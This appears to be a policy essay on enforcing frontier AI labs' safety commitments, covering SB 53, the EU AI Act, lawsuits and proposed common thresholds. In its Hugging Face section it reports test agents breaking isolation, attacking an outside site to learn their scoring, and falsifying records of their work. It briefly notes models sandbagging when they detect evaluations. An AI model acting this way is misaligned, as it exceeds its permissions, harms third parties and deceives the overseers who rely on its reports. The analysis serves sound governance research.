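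Anyone will be able to check in January whether each company has named an auditor. What the auditors will check is less clear, because the minimum standards for internal controls are not due until a month later. If those standards specify tests and records, the Accord could supply many of the common rules that the Seoul commitments left out. If they only require "appropriate" controls, the auditors will be measuring each of the six companies against its own idea of what is appropriate. Either way, the signatories took on these duties voluntarily.

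The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on November 9, is a weaker standard. It has no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, while Google and Meta did not. Others could fairly accuse a signatory of breaking its pledge if it learned of a serious incident and warned nobody, but a signatory that waited two months to warn them could reply that it had never agreed to a deadline.

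### The break-in at Hugging Face

One event shows how differently these texts classify the same conduct. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, and it meant to keep the AI agents isolated from one another and from the internet. METR sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, a safety research group, to study what happened. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Some also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own work, and agents had falsified them on a small scale in about 7%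 of the transcripts the investigators evaluated.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI disclosed its own role on July 21. The damage was modest. Hugging Face found that the agents accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

| Rulebook | Clause that applies | What an accuser must show | Who decides |
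|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity | That the models were at that level, that the test counted as such use, and that the safeguards were missing | OpenAI |
| Seoul commitments | Clause IV, on not developing a model whose risks the company cannot keep below its threshold | That the remaining risk was above OpenAI's threshold and that OpenAI went ahead | Nobody |
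| SB 53 | The duties to report critical safety incidents and to comply with one's own framework | That the event met the statutory definition, or that OpenAI broke its framework | The Attorney General, who can sue, and then a court |
| EU AI Act | Article 55, on reducing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents | That the Act applied to models under test, and that OpenAI failed in one of these duties | The European Commission, subject to review by the EU's courts |

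**OpenAI's own framework.** OpenAI argued in February that the misalignment safeguards were necessary only for a model with long-range autonomy. That argument would not help it much here, since the agents worked for days, shared out tasks and organised projects without direction. OpenAI's better defence is that a test is not a "deployment". Developers have good reason to remove some safeguards during tests, to learn what a model can do at its worst. But Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, including some running on a highly persistent internal model. A clause about large-scale internal use would protect very little if it did not cover a run of that size. An accuser would still need to know which safeguards were in place, which the investigation did not establish because it did not cover OpenAI's own inquiry and repairs.

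Clause IV of the Seoul commitments covers developing a model as well as deploying it, so an accuser would not have to show that anyone outside OpenAI was using these models. But the threshold in OpenAI's older framework covers only harm on a vast scale, and an attack that exposed five datasets does not by itself show that the risk was that high. A critic could argue that losing control of 700 capable agents reveals a much larger danger than the damage they happened to do. OpenAI could answer that it assessed the risk differently, and the signatories never chose anyone to settle such a disagreement.

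SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, which nobody has reported, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

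The falsified transcripts make this a closer case than the limited damage suggests. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deceit, so the exception for tests probably does not apply. OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, which grades a test and does not monitor anything. That reading is narrow, because agents that falsify their records mislead anyone who later relies on them. The last condition is the hardest to satisfy, because an accuser would have to link the event to a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

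People who know the law well are not equally sure whether the attack had to be reported. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. LawAI, a legal research institute, examined the California, New York and Illinois laws and called the answer "far from clear". The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, that none of them triggered California's law, and that OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen it.

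Even if no incident report was due, the Attorney General could argue that OpenAI broke its framework. That would bring the dispute about "large-scale internal deployment" before a judge, who could compel OpenAI to produce the records that outsiders lack.

**The EU AI Act.** The European Code of Practice requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. This rule is simpler to apply to a cyberattack than SB 53 because signatories do not have to estimate whether fifty people might have died. An accuser would still have to show that European law applied and that the breach was serious.

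Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) notes that some lawyers think this puts such tests outside the Act. Their reading has a sound basis in the text. Legislators wanted laboratories to be able to experiment without first meeting rules written for products.

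The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory or simulation. OpenAI had intended its test to stay inside one, so the exemption may still apply even though the agents reached the real world. A company could thus be better protected after losing control of a test than after openly running the same test on the internet. This odd result gives a court reason to hesitate.

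The Commission has two other arguments. First, the Act's preamble describes assessing and reducing systemic risks along a model's entire lifecycle, which providers could not do if their duties began only at launch. Second, one of the models involved may already have been on the European market. KQED reports that OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that it had not released, and OpenAI had previewed GPT-5.6 in June. If the preview put GPT-5.6 on the European market, OpenAI would have a much weaker claim to the exemption for that model than for the unreleased one, although it could say that the version under test was a different one.

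I think the exemption probably protects the tests of the unreleased model but may not protect those of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's duties under the Act were already in force in July, but the Commission could not fine providers until August 2. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as this month.

### Two lawsuits in November 2026

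California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 under two older bodies of law that are not specific to AI. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law lets the state stop conduct that interferes with rights shared by a whole community.

In the deception claim, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, while failing to follow its own internal policies and missing signs that agents had already escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to his office losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports a further allegation that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

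The nuisance claim concerns danger, regardless of what OpenAI had promised. Bonta alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, using a flawed environment and without proper oversight. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) cites OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri, who said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major laboratory had identified. Pusateri pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. His reply is a fair answer to the suggestion that OpenAI is unusually careless, but it does not address whether the company's assurances were true.

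The fines could be small. Bonta seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. The total would be much larger if the court counted every misleading statement separately. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations and asks for court orders changing how the company operates, which would probably matter more to it than the fines.

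Four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, brought the other case, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which took over xAI earlier in the year. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites alleged incidents in which agents acted without human control. In one, an agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. In another, an agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups allege that the companies know they cannot reliably control their systems and keep making them more powerful. They quote warnings by the companies' own leaders as evidence.

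This suit is closer to a common standard than Bonta's, since the groups accuse all five companies of the same wrong. But their central allegation is that building such systems is unacceptable in itself, so a company could lose even if it had kept every pledge. Unlike Bonta, the groups must also show that they lost money or property, because the Unfair Competition Law requires this of private plaintiffs. A dismissal on that ground would not settle whether the companies had behaved unfairly.

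### What a court ruling could settle

A judgment after trial could give outsiders much of what Hadfield and Weingast wanted from a common logic. It would be public and include reasons, and people who disagreed with it would still know that everyone else had seen it. If a court found OpenAI's assurances misleading, a bank deciding whether to keep buying from the company could read that finding instead of comparing frameworks, and expect other banks to have read it too.

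It is doubtful that either case will get that far. Companies often settle such suits without admitting fault, and bystanders learn from a settlement only that both sides preferred it to a trial. A trial court's decision also does not bind other California courts, so the first generally binding answer might come only from an appeal years later.

A verdict would also settle only the legal question the parties had argued. If a jury or judge rejected the deception claim because OpenAI's assurances were too general to mislead anyone, OpenAI might still have broken its framework. A finding that the tests were a public nuisance would be a judgment about danger and would not show that OpenAI had promised to test differently.

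Pledges outside the law are even harder to take to court. No court enforces the Seoul commitments themselves. SB 53 covers the framework that a developer publishes under that law, which for Anthropic is its compliance framework and not necessarily its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Deception law can help in some cases, but it works better against false statements about the present than against broken promises. Suppose Larkfield's website states that an outside team tests every dangerous model for a month, and no such team exists. A court can deal with that false statement whether or not any AI law applies. Suppose instead that Larkfield wrote "we will hire an outside team" and changed its mind a year later. The sentence was not false when Larkfield wrote it, unless Larkfield never meant to hire the team, so customers who feel betrayed may have no legal claim. They can still call it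 a breach if Larkfield went ahead without the team while the promise was in force.

Customers also have to decide sooner than courts do. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than two months after the attack on Hugging Face and more than two months before Bonta filed suit.

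## Writing a common minimum standard

Court rulings may take years, and most AI laws let each developer set its own thresholds. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to write a common minimum standard for each of the three risks that the largest developers track. They produced usable rules for cyberattacks and for automated AI research, but not for biological weapons.

### Estimating the harm from misuse

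Their method for misuse starts by sorting attacks into types, such as phishing or ransomware against large companies. For each type, they multiply three numbers:

expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They calculate this for a world with the AI model and a world without AI, then add up the differences for all types. They multiply the total by an exposure figure, which is 1 for public access and lower for stricter release conditions.

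For ransomware against large companies, for example, the researchers assume that without AI there are 50,000 attempts a year, half of which succeed and cost $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion in harm. They assume that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would bring 5,000 more attempts, of which 60% would succeed, adding 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year. Across ten types of attack, the added harm totals $67.9 billion if anyone can use the model.

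| Release condition | Assumed exposure, relative to public access | Estimated added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 200% | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 100% | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 45% to 60%, depending on the attacker | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.1% to 9%, depending on the attacker | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | Near zero | Under $0.01 billion |

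A developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of public access to bring the added harm below $1 billion. That figure comes from California's SB 53, but the comparison is loose because the law applies it to a single incident, while the added harm here is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes.

Anterola and colleagues make clear that many of their inputs are guesses. They took the worldwide cost of cybercrime, $500 billion a year, from other researchers, whose 90% confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose the rest of the main inputs themselves, including how that total divides among types of attack, how many extra attempts AI would cause, and how much each release condition reduces exposure.

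The 60% success rate comes from a simulated network attack that Mythos Preview completed in six of ten runs. When the researchers instead multiplied estimates for each phase of such an attack, they got 8.4%, which would reduce the $12 billion to $1.7 billion. They do not resolve the difference. Their sum also counts only the extra attempts. If the original 50,000 attempts also succeeded 60% of the time instead of 50%, ransomware against large companies alone would add another $20 billion.

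The estimate is a poor guide to where a capability threshold should go. Even a model that never completed the simulated attack would add $49.9 billion by this method, because phishing, email fraud and other common crimes make up most of the total. Models from before 2026 would therefore also far exceed the $1 billion line. The method is more useful for showing how much depends on who gets access, and what a developer would have to prove before claiming that vetting its users makes a model safe.

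### A minimum for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues therefore base their cyber minimum on a test result. A developer must strengthen its safeguards once a model completes all 32 steps of the simulated network attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. Testers fix the software and the number of runs in advance and let the model use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text it reads and writes. The researchers also outline higher steps for models that find unknown flaws or break into hardened targets by themselves, but they don't set exact triggers for these steps.

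The threshold is "more than zero" because no model before 2026 had completed the attack and people would keep arguing about a figure such as 5%. In April, the rule would have required stronger safeguards for both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview.

The test conditions matter as much as the threshold. A larger token budget raises a model's chance of success, and tests so far show no point at which this stops. More runs also make at least one success more likely. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten runs and a 92% chance in fifty, so a developer that could choose between the two would run ten to make a success less likely.

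The rule needs fixing because a single lucky run can trigger it. The researchers tried to prevent this by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, but with the interval they chose, that happens whenever the model succeeds even once. Requiring the lower end to exceed 1% would mean two successes in ten runs, though someone would then have to justify the choice of 1%.

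The minimum has also quickly become less useful. OpenAI said in September that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical level, so "more than zero" probably no longer distinguishes among the leading developers' best models. Customers could still learn something from it about developers that are catching up.

Anterola and colleagues call the rule verifiable but not yet enforceable, because no official body can punish a developer for failing to meet it. Customers could act on a published test result without waiting for such a body. They would find it harder to judge whether the safeguards were adequate, because they would need data on how often impostors pass identity checks or users get around a model's refusals.

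### Why there is no biological minimum

The same formula applies to biological weapons, but nobody has good numbers to put into it. Companies and police have recorded many thousands of cyberattacks, while sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that researchers cannot check an estimated success rate against past cases.

There is also no test comparable to the simulated network attack. Anterola and colleagues wanted a test that models had not mastered, that several organisations had validated, and that covered an attack from planning to delivery. Models have mastered the written questions about planning. On a test of practical virology, leading models score about 52% and human experts about 22%, but the test covers only part of the process.

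Anthropic's trials with human participants come closest to covering all of it. Participants who used Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. The ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just below the 2 that Anthropic had set as a warning sign. Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small, outsiders cannot repeat them, and Anthropic gave no margins of error. A model that detects such a trial may also give less help than it could.

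The researchers therefore describe only what a future minimum should look like. It would apply when expert estimates, with their uncertainty included, showed that a model had at least doubled an attacker's chance of success. The model would have to help mainly with the hardest practical stages, such as obtaining and preparing the material, because they think better planning alone changes little. That restriction fits awkwardly with their formula, which multiplies the chances at each stage, so doubling any one of them doubles the overall chance. If the overall chance was tiny to begin with, it would still be tiny after doubling.

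### Measuring a jump in AI progress

Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold for automated AI research based on speed. A developer crosses it when a model makes AI progress at least five times faster than its earlier trend for at least three months.

They arrived at this by comparing OpenAI's threshold with Anthropic's. OpenAI's threshold, five times normal progress for three months, yields 15 months of progress, 12 more than usual. Anthropic's, double the normal progress for a year, yields 24 months, also 12 more than usual. The researchers chose the fivefold version because it takes a more capable model to trigger it, so a company that accepts either rule should be able to accept this one.

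However, the two rules match only at those exact durations. If Larkfield's progress ran at four times the trend for a year, it would gain 36 extra months of progress, three times what Anthropic's rule requires, without ever crossing the fivefold threshold. A rule that counted accumulated extra progress would catch both a short burst and a long, slower acceleration.

To measure progress, the researchers use an index from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that combines many benchmarks into one score. They tried it on Mythos Preview, using scores that Anthropic had calculated with its own selection of benchmarks:

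- Claude Opus 4.5 came out on November 24, 2025, with a score of 145. Mythos Preview followed 134 days later with 161. A gain of 16 points in 134 days is 43.6 points a year.
- For the baseline, two earlier Claude models came out 357 days apart and scored 122 and 138, a rate of 16.4 points a year.
- The ratio is 43.6 / 16.4, or 2.66, which is well below five. To reach the line, Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175.

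Opus 4.6, which scored 152, came out between the two. Measured from that model, the ratio rises to 3.29, but the 61-day period is too short for the three-month rule.

A ratio of 2.66 does not by itself cross Anthropic's threshold, even though it is more than a doubling. One reason is that Anthropic measures a doubling over a full year, and 134 days is little more than a third of that. At the baseline rate, Claude would have gained 6 points in that time, and it gained 10 more than that. A full year at double the baseline rate would add about 16 points more than a year at the baseline rate. But Anthropic's rule also covers a doubling that the company expects, so it could not wait out the year if it believed the pace would last.

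The other reason is that automated research must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and an index of test scores cannot show this. Even people with inside access find it difficult to show. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

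Anterola and colleagues suggest that a sharp acceleration may justify more safety measures whatever its cause, since faster progress leaves less time to prepare for every other risk. A rule that ignored the cause would be much easier for outsiders to apply. It would also apply to a developer whose progress sped up merely because it had bought more chips.

A developer could evade the speed rule by delaying a release. Suppose a new model gains 32 points in 134 days, which is 5.3 times the baseline. If the developer waits two more weeks to release it, the ratio falls to 4.8 and the rule no longer applies, even though staff have been using the same model in the meantime. To detect this, auditors would need to know when training finished.

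### Perplexity as a shared measure

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a different measure, perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If a model sees the first three words and gives "chocolate" a probability of one in four, its perplexity on that word is 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely words. Researchers average over a long text and usually report the logarithm, called the loss, which is lower when the model predicts better.

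In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. He thinks perplexity tracks the underlying intelligence that other training methods draw on. He published OpenAI's own figures even though they help competitors see where the company stands.

Those figures cover 13 models, which OpenAI tested on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This means perplexity fell by about 14% a year instead of 2%. If Anterola and colleagues had used perplexity instead of their index, OpenAI would seem to have crossed the fivefold line. Whether a developer has crossed a threshold can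 therefore depend on the measure used, so a common minimum has to specify the measure as well as the multiple.

On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports two principles behind the proposal: developers could loosen the limits as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and they would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Perplexity would be the shared measure, and the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

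The post does not specify where that limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that ignored it, so nobody could break such a rule yet. Altman has presented the discussion of perplexity as a way to advance the standards companies promised under the White House Accord.

Anthropic replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published the company's loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that loss measures only pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict text. It does not cover the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks such as coding and receives rewards for good results.

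*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, sets out Kaplan's objections to a limit on loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also argues that a developer could evade the limit with almost no drawback by changing its training so that the loss looked worse but the model stayed just as strong.

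Finally, Kaplan objects that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may make models more likely to act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed practice tasks contributed to some recent incidents. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports a related warning from Anthropic that developers could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

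Companies' scores are also hard to compare. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that scores depend on the test data and on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 80. If the first has a perplexity of 2.7 per token, the second has 3.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that readers can compare only the shapes of the two companies' curves, since each company used its own data and units. An outside tester could reduce this problem by giving every model the same secret text and scoring per character.

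Perplexity still has advantages. It has remained informative while models mastered one benchmark after another, and Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called it a natural measure to track and set limits around. Kaplan's objections apply most strongly to a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed combining loss with other measurements. Kaplan would add measures of a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to the dangers, but competitors would have to agree on a definition and a test for each.

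*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log all their computing work and publish the share that goes to making models more capable. In one example, slowing down means cutting that share from 66% to 20%. Dean and Larsen concede that a determined company could cheat under the basic version, but estimate that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. Auditors would still need a rule for deciding which research improves capabilities.

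### Thresholds, procedures or an interpreter

A common minimum can set shared thresholds, or only shared procedures, such as deadlines for publishing safety reports. Alternatively, developers could keep their own rules and accept a permanent body's decisions about what those rules mean.

| | Common thresholds | Common procedures | Standing interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clarity** | High with a fixed public test; low with words such as "significant" | High, since most questions concern dates and documents | Low at first, then better with each published ruling |
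| **Cost** | High, because testers must run secure tests on every new model | Low | Moderate, or high if it also investigates facts |
| **Ways to game it** | Train for the test, choose favourable settings or delay a release | Publish on time but reveal little | Write vaguer promises or withhold facts |
| **Speed of revision** | Slow, because competitors must agree on a new test | Slow, but changes are seldom necessary | Fast for interpretation, but only developers can change their rules |

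Only common thresholds would make Larkfield and Norcott hold back equally dangerous models. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026), the founder of the US government's AI testing centre calls for public, standardised tests. But *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schonberger and Marco, 2026) warns that benchmarks fail to capture how models "perform for the test". Publishing the pass mark and the method while keeping the questions secret would help against developers who train for the test, but not against a model that recognises it is being tested.

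Procedures are easier to agree on. Companies with very different views of biological risk could all promise to publish a safety report by the day outsiders first get access to a model, to give 30 days' notice before loosening a policy, and to report a serious incident within five days of learning of it. Under the first rule, Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been 22 days late, whatever the company called the release. Incident reports do need a shared definition of "serious", and that definition was a problem for California's law after the attack on Hugging Face.

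Some of these disclosures could use common measures before anyone agrees on limits. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Regular figures would show changes even while people disagreed about how much was too much. But procedures do not make a dangerous model safe. Norcott could report honestly and on time that its model coaches novices in making a virus, and then release the model anyway.

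An interpreter would help most with promises developers have already made. It could rule, for example, on whether giving a model to forty laboratories counts as a "release" under Larkfield's policy. Like the private judge in the model of medieval fairs, it would spare customers from working out the answer themselves. It should also take questions in advance. If OpenAI had asked an interpreter whether its safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex depended on long-range autonomy, everyone would have known the answer before the launch.

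Developers might respond by writing vaguer promises. The interpreter could discourage this by reading ambiguous wording against the company that wrote it, and by declaring some clauses too vague to count as commitments. The interpreter would also need funding that no single developer could withdraw after an unwelcome ruling.

The closest existing model is the outside evaluator who works inside a company. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's own safety claims and publish the results. They would need access to secret information, and a company might redact much of what they found, as Anthropic did with METR. Deciding what a published promise means requires far less secret information. A ruling that sharing a model with forty laboratories counts as a release could be published in full, even if the model's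 test results had to be redacted.

Procedures and an interpreter are therefore the sensible place to start. They are easier to adopt than common thresholds, and developers can agree on them before the science of testing is settled. Developers could then add thresholds one risk at a time, beginning with cyberattacks, for which a usable test exists.

### The case for variety

The main argument against a uniform rule is that it may lock in a poor measure. Suppose developers had agreed in 2023 to stop at a loss slightly lower than GPT-4's. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 had much the same loss almost three years later, because OpenAI's progress came mostly from later stages of training. The limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed a series of more capable reasoning models. Developers that stayed within it could have claimed throughout that they were following the industry's safety standard.

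*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that much of the talk about auditing AI companies is premature. Companies do not make standardised safety claims that auditors could check, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Until such a method exists, companies may learn more by trying different tests than by all running the same one. This is a good reason to delay a common threshold for loss of control, but a weak reason to delay common disclosure, because others can learn from an experiment only if they can see the results.

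A uniform rule may also be only as strict as the weakest company's rule. Anterola and colleagues chose the less demanding of OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules on automated research because a minimum that one of the companies rejected would not be common. They reply that a company can still hold itself to a stricter rule than the minimum. Anthropic could keep its doubling rule, and it would still break its own promise if it ignored that rule, even if its progress never reached the fivefold threshold.

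That answers the formal objection but not the commercial one. Suppose thirty of Larkfield's large customers would leave if it dropped the month of outside testing from its policy. Larkfield would lose $60 million to save $50 million, so it keeps the rule. Now suppose a common minimum requires only a week of testing, and half of those customers decide that any company meeting it is safe enough. Dropping the month would then lose Larkfield only $30 million. Even if the remaining week of testing costs $10 million, Larkfield would save $40 million and come out ahead by weakening its policy.

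The minimum would still improve Norcott's conduct, since Norcott had done no outside testing. The public is safer overall only if Norcott's new week of testing prevents more harm than Larkfield's three lost weeks would have. To protect stricter policies, the minimum could require a developer to announce in advance that it was dropping to the common level and explain why. It could also expire after a year unless the signatories renewed it, so a company that wanted to keep an outdated test would have to persuade the others.
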